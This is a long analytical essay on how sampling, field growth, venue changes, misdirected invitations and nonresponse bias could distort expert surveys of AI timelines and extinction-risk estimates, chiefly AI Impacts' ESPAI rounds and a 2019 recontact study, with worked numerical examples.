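Sociologists therefore prefer groups that people cannot join or leave. *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change* distinguishes relatively permanent characteristics, such as race, from temporary ones, such as political preference. For AI researchers, the permanent characteristics would include year of first publication and country of first degree.

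Suppose an analyst sorts the invented field by year of first publication. If 15 established researchers were converted, the entry groups keep their shares while their averages rise, so the formula correctly gives a composition effect of zero. Suppose instead that nobody changes their mind and 100 newcomers, 40 of them specialists, join the original 100. Specialists are again 25% of the total. The established researchers still average 10.2% and the newcomers average 16.8%, so the mean is 13.5%. The newcomers have no first-round average, but if the analyst assumes that their views would have been the same then, the formula correctly treats the whole 3.3-point rise as composition. Sorting by year of first publication therefore lets the analyst distinguish two histories that look the same when researchers are sorted by specialism.

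Groups fixed in advance fail when the mix of respondents changes within each group. Suppose the field neither grows nor changes its mind, but worried researchers become more willing to answer, so specialists rise from 10% to 25% of respondents within every entry group. Each entry group's average then rises from 10.2% to 13.5%. The shares of the entry groups haven't changed, so the composition effect is zero and the formula wrongly treats all 3.3 points as changed opinion. Fixed groups also tend to differ less in opinion than groups defined by interest in safety. If researchers who first published before 2015 averaged 9% and later entrants 12%, a 15-point shift between them would move the mean by less than half a point. A small composition effect from such a grouping is therefore weak evidence that the sample stayed the same in ways that affect the mean.

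An analyst with only anonymous results from repeated cross-sections does best to group respondents in two ways, by interest in safety and by year of entry. If the composition effect is small under both groupings, changed opinion becomes the more likely explanation. If the groupings give different results, the analyst cannot tell from the data whether the cause is conversion or selective response. Surveying the same people again is more direct because it compares each person with themselves, so a change of mind cannot move anyone into a different group.

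### The researchers whom Zhang's team asked twice

In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 AI researchers who had responded to the 2016 survey, and sent a similar questionnaire to a new sample (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). As far as they knew, nobody had gone back to the same respondents for a forecast of AI progress before. The table gives the study's design and main results. Its dates are the years by which the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance.

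| | New sample | Recontacted sample |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 2,652, all authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences | 352, all respondents to the 2016 survey |
| Responses | 524 (20%) | 84 (24%) |
| People in the HLMI comparison | 289 | 49 |
| What machines must do | Almost all (over 90%) of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers |
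| Forecast in 2016 | 2058, from the full 2016 sample | 2062, from the same 49 people |
| Forecast in 2019 | 2060 | 2076 |

The 2016 figure is 2058 here rather than the published 2061 because Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and combined the forecasts differently. They took the median of each of the two parameters of the respondents' fitted curves, instead of averaging the curves.

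The published forecast shifted by only two years, while the people who answered twice moved theirs fourteen years later. As in the second case in the table of invented cases, newcomers who expected HLMI sooner could have hidden a real change among established researchers. The samples also answered different questions. Machines could meet the new definition without being cheaper than people and without mastering the last tenth of tasks, so HLMI in the new sense should arrive earlier. The gap between 2060 and 2076 may come from the definitions, the people, or both, and the survey design cannot separate them. If Zhang's team had randomly given half of the new sample the 2016 definition, they could have measured each effect.

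The comparison of the 49 with themselves does not have that problem, since they received the 2016 wording both times. Their forecasts moved later along the whole curve. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI went from 2037 to 2042, the year with a 90% chance went from 2105 to 2134, and the combined probability of HLMI by 2050 fell from 31% to 18%. The shift was not statistically significant. Zhang's team used two tests, which measure the distance between forecast curves in different ways, and obtained p-values of 0.10 and 0.11, so differences this large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

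The 49 also divide into two groups whose answers moved differently. Twenty-two were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. Their median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, and a separate test of this group gave a p-value of 0.03. The other 27 were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. Their median for an even chance went from 47 years in 2016 to 40 years in 2019, or from about 2063 to about 2059, and the test found no difference (p = 0.86). If the researchers had really come to expect HLMI later, the answers to both versions of the question should have shown it, but the fourteen-year shift comes mostly from the 22 people who gave probabilities.

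The mean was nearly useless with so few respondents. Among the 27 who supplied years, the mean time until a 90% chance of HLMI fell from 11,315 years in 2016 to 625 years in 2019, while the median hardly changed, from 97 to 100. One or two enormous answers must account for the drop in the mean.

A group of 49 can reveal a large change that most of its members share, but it can neither detect nor rule out a change of the size seen in ESPAI. Suppose its members had answered the extinction question in both 2023 and 2024. A rise like ESPAI's, of four or five percentage points in the share giving at least a 10% chance, would be about two people. If two members moved from below 10% to 10% or more and none moved the other way, that would be very weak evidence of a real shift, because two random changes would go in the same direction half the time. For the change to be significant on a conventional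 test, six members would have to move up and none down. That is a net shift of 12 points, more than twice the rise in ESPAI.

The 49, who are 14% of the original 352, may not represent the 2016 respondents either. Zhang's team found that 14% of everyone who answered the second time had taken their undergraduate degrees in Asia, compared with 29% of everyone who did not answer. In both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI considerably sooner than those who had studied in North America, although Zhang's team warns that the 2019 result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons made. No single background trait significantly predicted who replied when all were considered together. Still, the 49 had forecast a slightly later date for HLMI in 2016 than the whole sample, and losing this many members is a problem for any panel.

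In the same study, milestone forecasts also moved in different directions for new and returning respondents. Researchers in the new sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents had for 13 of 18 concrete milestones. The forecast for an AI system writing a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The dates were earlier even though the condition was stricter, since the 2016 question asked when a milestone would be feasible and the 2019 question asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. Among the returning respondents who supplied years, milestone forecasts moved later (p = 0.04), though each milestone had fewer than ten pairs of answers to compare. That might be a real difference between the two populations, or the returning respondents might have been allowing for the stricter condition.

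The last comparison is about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). Across everyone who answered in 2016 or 2019, the average rose by 0.09 between the surveys (p = 0.08). Among the 68 people who answered this question both times, it changed by −0.006, with a standard error of 0.092. The returning respondents' true change could therefore plausibly have been anything from −0.19 to +0.17. That range includes the whole rise of 0.09, so the results don't establish a composition effect, in which the field seems to grow more optimistic because different people answered. Zhang and colleagues recommended that future studies follow larger samples for longer than three years.

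## Field growth, conference authors and researchers in industry

For each round of ESPAI, AI Impacts invites recent authors at leading venues. That rule has stayed almost the same, but the pool of eligible authors has changed because the conferences have grown about tenfold in a decade, AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, and the companies that build the most advanced systems now publish less.

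### A fixed rule in a growing field

Five of the six venues that ESPAI now uses are conferences: AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,206 papers at these five in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. These counts imply growth of about 26% a year, which is somewhat exaggerated because IJCAI did not meet in 2014.

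Growth on this scale implies that many authors each year are new. Suppose 100 people publish at the conferences in one year and 126 in the next. Even if all 100 return, 26 of the 126 (21%) were not there the year before. If only 60 return, 66 of the 126 (52%) were not there. With the same return rate in a field of constant size, the figure would be 40%. In general, if the number of authors grows by a fraction g in a year and a fraction r of the earlier authors publish again, then:

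share of authors who did not publish there the year before = 1 − r ÷ (1 + g)

Some of those 66 will have published before and skipped a year, so fewer than 66 are first-time authors. The return rate matters less over a decade. If the number of authors grew as fast as the number of papers, authors from 2014 would have made up only a tenth of the 2024 total even if all of them had published again.

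The number of authors has probably grown faster than the number of papers. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, or 1.6 per paper. For the 2022 ESPAI, AI Impacts invited a random half of its list, about 4,300 people, so the full list must have had about 8,600, or 2.4 per paper. Part of the increase per paper may come from a better search for email addresses.

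The paper counts in the table below come from Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. The last column gives the number of people or addresses on each survey's list.

| Year of the papers | NeurIPS and ICML papers | ICLR papers | Survey of that year's authors | Size of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,627 | 337 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (NeurIPS and ICML) | 2,652 |
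| 2021 | 3,512 | 859 | ESPAI 2022 (NeurIPS and ICML) | About 8,600, half of them invited |
| 2022 | 3,918 | 1,094 | ESPAI 2023 (six venues) | 20,066 |
| 2023 | 5,083 | 1,573 | ESPAI 2024 (six venues) | 19,874 |
| 2025 | 8,688 | 3,703 | – | – |

Even if AI Impacts invited everyone from its 2022 list again in 2023, 79% of the people on the 2023 list were new. The HLMI forecast therefore moved 13 years earlier between two largely different groups of people.

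The 2023 and 2024 rounds used the same venues, so growth is the main reason to expect new people in the 2024 pool. Papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR increased by 15% from 2021 to 2022 and by 33% from 2022 to 2023. If 60% of authors return each year, the share who had not published there the year before was 48% for the 2023 round and 55% for the 2024 round. For that seven-point increase to explain the whole 2.1-point rise in the mean probability of extinction, newcomers' estimates would need to be about 30 points higher than everyone else's.

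A gap that wide is very unlikely. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. That doesn't rule out a smaller difference, since less experience and a later start in the field could affect people's answers in opposite ways. But newcomers alone can't explain the rise between those two rounds.

Coakley's team and Khanbayov and Kurban counted papers rather than people, so the number of new authors and their seniority are still estimates. An analyst could measure turnover directly by matching names across years in the public conference proceedings. This would be easiest for AI Impacts, which already has its own lists of names.

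The subjects authors work on have also changed. Khanbayov and Kurban used software to extract keywords from papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two conferences outside ESPAI's list, ACL (on language) and CVPR (on computer vision). Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" until 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from under 4% in 2022 to 8% in 2023 and 19% in 2025.

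People who work on language models may well hold different views of risk, but the four-point increase in their share between 2022 and 2023 is too small to have moved ESPAI's averages much. The effect would be larger in a survey of people who published in 2025. If language-model researchers gave estimates 10 points higher than others, their larger share would raise the mean by about 1.1 points compared with the 2024 round. Some of that rise could still come from researchers changing their minds, if they had moved into the subject from elsewhere in AI.

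### From two venues to six

AI Impacts made its largest change to the list in 2023, when it chose to add ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). It describes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as top-tier machine learning conferences and JMLR as the field's top journal. It says that people often rank AAAI and IJCAI slightly lower, and that both cover a wider range of AI topics. The added venues therefore brought in more people from outside machine learning.

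Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents from the original venues with those from the added venues and report that the two groups held similar opinions. AI Impacts also notes that answers on existential risk stayed similar after the expansion. The comparison within the 2023 round is better evidence, because a change in the mix of respondents can hide a change of opinion between rounds.

The comparison is reassuring only to the extent that it could have detected a small difference. Suppose that half of the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question in 2023 came from the added venues. A conventional test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about eight percentage points in the share who gave a probability of at least 10%. It could easily miss a gap of five points, which would shift the overall share by about 2.5 points because the added venues would supply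 half of the answers.

The added venues could explain small changes in the results but not large ones. The biggest shift in opinion about risk between 2022 and 2023 was the fall from 48% to 38% in the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. For the added venues to explain all of it, respondents from NeurIPS and ICML would have had to stay at 48% and those from the other venues to be at 28%. With 2,704 answers, a comparison of the two groups would almost certainly detect a gap that large.

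The same reasoning applies only roughly to the HLMI date, which is not an average. If people from the original venues had not changed their forecast, people from the added venues would have had to expect HLMI about 25 years sooner than them to pull the combined date forward by 13 years. Grace and colleagues would not have described groups that far apart as similar. The added venues could still account for two or three of the 13 years.

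AI Impacts could remove the effect of the added venues on the trend by recalculating the 2023 and 2024 results for NeurIPS and ICML authors only. The sample would be smaller, but probably still larger than the 738 people who answered in 2022.

### The wrongly invited

AI Impacts removed 472 people, who had sent 23% of the replies, from the December 2024 results because they had been wrongly invited. The 1,580 in the title of the published results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, includes only the people who remained. Portfolio reports the removal but gives no cause.

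The most likely cause is mistakes in matching the names on papers to email addresses. Many researchers share a name, and different Chinese names can have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, so a search can easily find someone else's address. AI Impacts acknowledges that its process for contacting people, including how it finds their addresses, has varied in many small ways between rounds. If mismatched addresses are the cause, they would be most common for authors with Chinese names, and the real authors would never have received an invitation.

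The size of the list also suggests that something went wrong. The number of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR grew by a third between the conference years AI Impacts used for its last two rounds, but the number of addresses fell slightly, from 20,066 to 19,874. If the wrong people were as likely to reply as the right ones, about 4,600 of the invitations went to the wrong people and about 15,300 to the right ones. Either AI Impacts reached a much smaller proportion of eligible authors than in 2023, or the 2023 list also contained many wrong addresses.

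It therefore matters whether anyone checked the earlier rounds in the same way. AI Impacts' FAQ, written ten months after the 2024 round, describes no such check. Grace and colleagues count all 2,778 people who replied in 2023 as respondents.

An unchecked error in 2023 could distort the comparison with 2024 in either direction. Suppose that 23% of the 2023 respondents were also the wrong people. Across the three wordings of the extinction question, about 46.5% of all respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance. If only 35% of the wrong people did so, the figure for the real authors was about 50%, and the rise to 51% in 2024 almost disappears. If 58% did, the figure for the real authors was about 43%, and the true rise was eight points instead of four or five. These shares are invented, but they show that a difference in data cleaning could produce a change as large as the one AI Impacts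 measured.

AI Impacts could repeat the 2024 check on the 2023 respondents if it still has their names or addresses. Otherwise it could publish the 2024 results with and without the 472 replies. If the two versions barely differed, it would matter much less whether anyone had checked the earlier rounds.

### Where researchers studied

Growth matters most when the fastest-growing groups hold distinctive opinions. The best-documented difference is that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia give earlier dates for HLMI than those who studied in North America. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported this difference for the first round, and Grace and colleagues found it again in 2022 and 2023.

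In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia also gave a higher median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment than respondents overall, but invitees who had studied there were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee. AI Impacts concludes that a survey without this bias would find HLMI "to be sooner and more risky". Critics suspect the opposite bias, that the survey attracts people who are worried about AI.

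The direction is clear, but the effect on averages is probably small. Suppose that 40% of the people invited had studied in Asia. At 84% of the average response rate, they would make up 33.6% of respondents, 6.4 points too few. If their mean estimate of the probability of extinction were six points higher than everyone else's, the overall mean would be about 0.4 points too low.

A constant bias cancels out when rounds are compared, so the trend would shift only if the group's share changed. If researchers who had studied in Asia went from 40% to 50% of those invited, and still replied at 84% of the average rate, their share of respondents would rise by 8.4 points. With the same six-point gap, the mean would rise by half a point, about a quarter of the rise between 2023 and 2024. Such growth would also bring the HLMI date forward, so it would push both published trends in the direction they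 have moved.

It is harder to tell how fast the group has grown. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined author affiliations on every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found that the three main hubs were Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco. This suggests that many authors now work in Asia, but affiliations don't show where people studied, and a researcher in San Francisco may have a first degree from Beijing or Delhi.

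### Company researchers on the list

Hiring by companies changes ESPAI's list in two ways. Firms recruit many researchers, particularly students and postdocs, soon after they publish at a leading conference, so some who wrote their papers at universities have moved to companies by the time they are invited. For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts used papers from 2023, so researchers had up to two years to move. But researchers who join large technology firms lose the publishing lead they had over those who took university posts, and anyone who stops publishing drops off the list.

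Most authors on the list are therefore likely to be academics, even in the subjects where companies lead. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) examines 5,889 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. It counts 4,851 papers with authors from academia and 1,425 with authors from industry, including some with authors from both.

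"Industry" here covers every kind of company, including the few "frontier companies" that build the most capable systems. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the 2024 round think people at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because these companies have published less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes names.

Choosing experts by experience doesn't solve the problem either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Nearly all of its 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 227 whose type of organisation is recorded, 102 worked at universities and only nine (4%) at frontier companies.

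Missing these people has little effect on the average opinion of AI researchers, because there are few of them. Suppose frontier-company staff fell from 5% to 2% of ESPAI respondents, and they gave a mean probability of extinction of 30% while everyone else gave 16%. The overall mean would fall by about 0.4 percentage points (0.03 × 14), which would slightly hide a rise in concern.

The number of respondents from frontier companies matters most to anyone who wants to know what the people building the most advanced systems think. If 2% of the 1,580 respondents in 2024 worked at frontier companies, that is about 32 people. Only half of all respondents received the general wording of the extinction question in 2023. If the 2024 survey divided respondents the same way, about 16 of the 32 would have answered that question, too few for their median to show a trend.

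### Comparing industry with academia

AI Impacts compared industry with academia in 2023, and both groups gave a median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment of at least 5%, so the worry is not confined to one sector. The medians show little about how far apart the sectors are, because so many people answer exactly 5% or 10%. If 25% of one group and 45% of the other gave at least a 10% chance, both medians could still be 5%. The share of each group at or above 10%, or each group's mean, would show the difference. Those figures would still combine the staff of frontier companies with researchers at banks, carmakers and small start-ups.

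Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Some worked at frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and others at universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in what AI systems can do.

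The sample is too small to estimate the size of the difference across the field, and the researchers chose whom to interview. Still, the finding suggests staff at frontier companies and academics differ more about how fast AI will progress than about whether the danger exists. If so, losing company authors from ESPAI would make its HLMI date later than in a more complete survey, but its answers on risk might barely change.

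The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of AI experts in the United States used a somewhat wider sampling frame. It recruited speakers as well as authors from AI conferences, so it could reach company staff who present their work without publishing it. According to Portfolio, 56% of these experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the American public.

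Pew's result need not contradict ESPAI's, because many researchers are both hopeful and worried. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Pew's question also covered one country over twenty years, while ESPAI's covers the long run for all of humanity. Because the questions differ, comparing the two surveys would not show whether adding speakers to the sampling frame makes a sample more optimistic. Pew or AI Impacts could test that by asking speakers and authors the same question in the same year.

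### How an employer might affect answers

If industry and academia do differ, people disagree about why. Company researchers may know more, since they work with systems months before the public sees them. The gap that Field and colleagues found fits this explanation. Portfolio also reports a result that fits it, from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

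Both results fit other explanations equally well, because heads of companies have investors to persuade and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company. A better test would check whether employees or outsiders more accurately forecast events in the next year or two. If employees did, their longer-term forecasts would deserve more weight, though accuracy about next year's systems would not make them experts on extinction risk.

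Researchers' financial interests are a reason for suspicion, but they could bias answers in either direction. An employee who owns shares may gain if investors believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and may lose if governments respond to warnings with strict regulation. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has encouraged people to be suspicious of her own statements because an AI company pays her. The Czech technology site SMARTmania quotes her in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article about a series of video interviews with current and former company staff. Her warning is fair, but it isn't evidence of bias. ESPAI's comparison of industry with academia can't show whether owning shares affects answers, because it doesn't separate people who own shares in AI companies from those who don't.

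Employees may also say less in public than they believe. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. He has also accused both companies of playing down how powerful their systems could become, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

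Coxon was in a position to hear such conversations, but outsiders can't check his account, and he was explaining why he had resigned. Some of his former colleagues speak openly. The Los Angeles Times quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. If Coxon is right, an anonymous survey should find more concern among company staff than their public statements suggest. Confidentiality duties may make some employees reluctant to take part, but they are less likely to affect the answers, because a probability reveals almost nothing about an unreleased system.

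The evidence is best on selection, meaning who takes a job at these companies, who stays and who agrees to talk. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, had filmed 22 interviews and released 12 when SMARTmania's article about them appeared. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more.

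These figures are much higher than ESPAI's median for extinction and disempowerment combined, but Palisade warns against treating its interviewees as typical. It found them through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and safety teams were over-represented. Such a sample can shift the mean a lot. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers who give a mean probability of 30% and 900 other researchers who give a mean of 10%. The mean across all 1,000 is 12%, but if half of the interviewees come from the safety team, the mean of the interviews would be 20%.

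Concern about AI can also lead people to stay at AI companies or to leave them. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Both kinds of decision would affect the opinions measured by surveys of company staff over time. When a worried employee resigns, the average estimate of the risk among those who remain falls.

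## Response rates and nonresponse bias

Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts contacted for the December 2024 round of ESPAI did not reply. A low response rate does not by itself bias the results, but the people who replied may be more worried about AI than those who did not.

Suppose an organisation invites 1,000 researchers. Half would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 4% and half at 20%, so the true mean is 12%. If 50 from each half reply, the response rate is 10% and the mean of the replies is correct. If 40 of the less worried and 60 of the more worried reply, the response rate is still 10%, but the mean is 13.6%, which is 1.6 points too high. If 200 of the less worried and 300 of the more worried reply, the response rate rises to 50%, but the mean is still 13.6% because the more worried researchers are still one and a half times as likely to reply.

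Statisticians write the error this way:

bias of the respondents' mean = covariance of answering and opinion ÷ response rate

The covariance is the average, over everyone invited, of each person's response (1 if they answer, 0 if they don't) times their opinion, minus the response rate times the true mean. With 40 and 60 replies, the average is (40 × 4 + 60 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = 1.36, and the response rate times the true mean is 0.10 × 12 = 1.2. The covariance is 0.16, and the bias is 0.16 ÷ 0.10 = 1.6 points. With 200 and 300 replies, the covariance is 0.8 and the bias is 0.8 ÷ 0.50, again 1.6 points.

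A high response rate is still useful, because it limits how large the bias can be. Suppose 70% of the people invited reply, and 40% of those give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The share among everyone invited must lie between 28%, if none of the others would say so, and 58%, if all of them would. With a response rate of 15%, the share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

Some medical journals refuse to publish surveys with low response rates, as a commenter called lilly noted in a discussion of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post announcing the 2023 results. According to lilly, the threshold is more than 60% at JAMA and more than 65% at the BMJ. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that 15% is typical or high for this kind of survey. It cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000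 people. These comparisons are a fair defence of the organisers' effort, but they don't show whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

### What 1,580 answers are worth

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, found a way to express this kind of bias as a loss of sample size. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), he asks how many randomly chosen respondents would give an equally accurate result:

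effective sample size = f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ ρ²

Here f is the fraction of the population that answers, and ρ is the correlation between answering and opinion. In the example with 40 and 60 replies, f is 0.10 and ρ is about 0.067, so the effective sample size is 0.111 ÷ 0.0044, or 25. The 100 replies are about as accurate as 25 replies from people picked at random.

Meng's own example was the 2016 American presidential election. Large surveys had together questioned about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters. Because the election result showed Donald Trump's actual vote share, Meng could calculate the correlation between answering a survey and supporting Trump, which was about −0.005. Even that small correlation made the 2.3 million answers only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

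The December 2024 round of ESPAI had 1,580 respondents from 19,874 invitations, or 8%. The respondent count excludes people AI Impacts had invited by mistake, but the invitation count includes them. If the correlation between responding and the answer given were 0.05, the effective sample size would be about 35 (the odds of responding, 0.086, divided by 0.05², or 0.0025). Using all 2,052 replies would raise it only to about 46. For a share near one half, a random sample of 35 has a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for a random sample of 1,580.

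In a survey like this one, even a correlation of 0.05 would mean that about 9.5% of worried researchers answered and about 6.8% of the others, which is plausible. Nobody knows the real correlation for ESPAI, because there is no election result to compare with the survey and learn what nonrespondents think. An analyst also can't borrow a correlation from a survey with a different response rate. In the example of the 1,000 researchers, worried people were one and a half times as likely to answer in both cases, yet the correlation was 0.067 with a 10% response rate and 0.2 with a 50% rate. The ratio of the two groups' response rates is easier to reason about.

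### If worried researchers answer more often

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, used this ratio in his reply to lilly. About 40% of respondents had put at least a 10% probability on extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and he asked what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others. The calculation uses odds, meaning the share who are worried divided by the share who are not:

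observed odds = true odds × (response rate of the worried ÷ response rate of the others)

If worried researchers are three times as likely to reply to a survey as the rest, the true share who are worried can be found by dividing the observed odds by three. An observed share of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67, and dividing by three gives 0.22, or a share of 18% (Christiano rounded it to 20%). For example, if 200 of 1,100 researchers are worried, and 30% of them reply but only 10% of the others do, there are 60 worried replies and 90 others, so 40% of respondents are worried.

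Christiano thought a threefold effect implausibly large, because the invitation had presented the survey as about progress in AI and he saw no obvious reason for views on risk to affect replies so strongly. He also cited the "piranha problem", statisticians' argument that many large and independent influences on one behaviour can't coexist, because they would swamp each other. If views on risk alone doubled the chance of answering, other opinions and circumstances should have equally large effects. The largest differences the organisers had found were about 1.5-fold, for instance between academics and industry researchers, and he thought this a reasonable guess for the effect of opinion too. With a 1.5-fold difference, an observed 40% could correspond to a true figure of about 30% or 50%.

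The comparison with demographic groups is only a rough guide. Views on risk could have a larger effect on who responds than seniority does, because they are more closely related to the survey's subject. But a crowded inbox or a high salary may keep people from answering far more often than their opinions do.

Christiano's critic lilly had heard from a computer science professor that the survey's results didn't match the level of concern among friends and colleagues. Grace asked why the professor's impression should be less biased than the survey, and Christiano said the results broadly matched his own impression of academics. One professor's acquaintances are a much smaller and less random sample than ESPAI's respondents, so the professor's impression is weak evidence either way.

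### AI Impacts' case that the bias is small

Critics usually claim that so many worried researchers responded that they produced the 5% median. AI Impacts answers this claim in several steps, some much stronger than others.

AI Impacts' 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The invitation matters most because nearly all selection happens at this stage. Of the 15,681 people with working addresses who did not answer, about 15,200 (97%) never opened the survey. They could still have recognised Grace's name or the organisations behind the survey. In 2022 she sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which has long warned of catastrophe from AI) and none at all. Every combination of logos drew replies from 8–9% of recipients before reminders, and the differences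 between affiliations looked like noise.

Grace says the logo comparison was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. It also measured only the response rate, which would stay the same if the logo attracted some worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics. The reminders offer a better test, because they roughly doubled the response rate that year, to 17%. If those who answered only after several reminders were less worried than those who answered at once, the people who never answered would probably be less worried still.

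AI Impacts also pays respondents $50. Christiano argues that people who answer for the money are less likely to be answering because of their views, although payment may attract more academics and junior researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also suspects that junior people are overrepresented. She told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. Having more junior respondents may do little harm, since seniority made little difference to the 2023 answers about extremely bad outcomes. Paying more might not raise the response rate much. Grace had offered $100 the year before, and "if anything it lowered the response rate", though lilly doubted that the drop was more than chance.

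About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the last page. As a worst case, AI Impacts supposes that the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, and that the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the second extinction question. The true median would then lie at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%, so dropping out cannot explain the 5% median.

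AI Impacts also argues that if the extinction questions had led many sceptics to avoid the survey, more people would have quit on reaching them. That inference is weaker, because people who disapprove may finish anyway. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. The 95% also excludes the 492 people who looked at the opening pages and answered nothing. AI Impacts points out that only the third page mentions extinction, and that many of them had probably left before it. If all 492 would have given less than a 10% chance, the share of people giving at least 10% would fall from about 46.5% to 39.5%.

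AI Impacts acknowledges that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, and a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the safety community's share. If people in this group were three times as likely to respond as others, and 80% of them gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, then equal response rates would reduce the group to under 4% of respondents and lower the overall share giving at least a 10% chance by only about 2.5 points.

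AI Impacts' best argument is that respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. People who have hardly thought about a question are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it, and are less likely to have heard of the organisers. This makes it very hard to maintain that the 5% came from people who were already strongly worried about AI.

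The 5% may not express a considered view. Joshua Blake, who posted a review of the paper in the same discussion, guessed that many people enter 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". Christiano considered the lack of thought behind the answers a much larger complication than nonresponse. Excluding people who have thought about risk reduces one kind of selection bias, but leaves the answers with the least reasoning behind them.

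AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied in 2023 and compared them with those who had. Most groups responded at similar rates. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about one in ten of those invited. If women's mean estimate were five points lower than men's, their lower response rate would raise the overall mean by less than 0.2 points. The comparison can reveal selection by gender or country of study, but not whether people with similar backgrounds were more or less likely to respond because of their views on risk.

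### Researchers who refuse because of their views

Some sceptics deliberately decline to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, "as in previous years", and that several asked respondents to assume that someone would eventually build HLMI. He evidently knew the survey series already, so a vague invitation could not have hidden its subject from him.

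In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to quickly explain why they were not taking part. Only twelve of the thousands who did not answer used it. Two of them cited the research's likely effects, saying it could help campaigns to slow AI down or draw attention to long-term risks and away from systemic problems. Others may have said they had no time but would have found time for a subject that worried them more.

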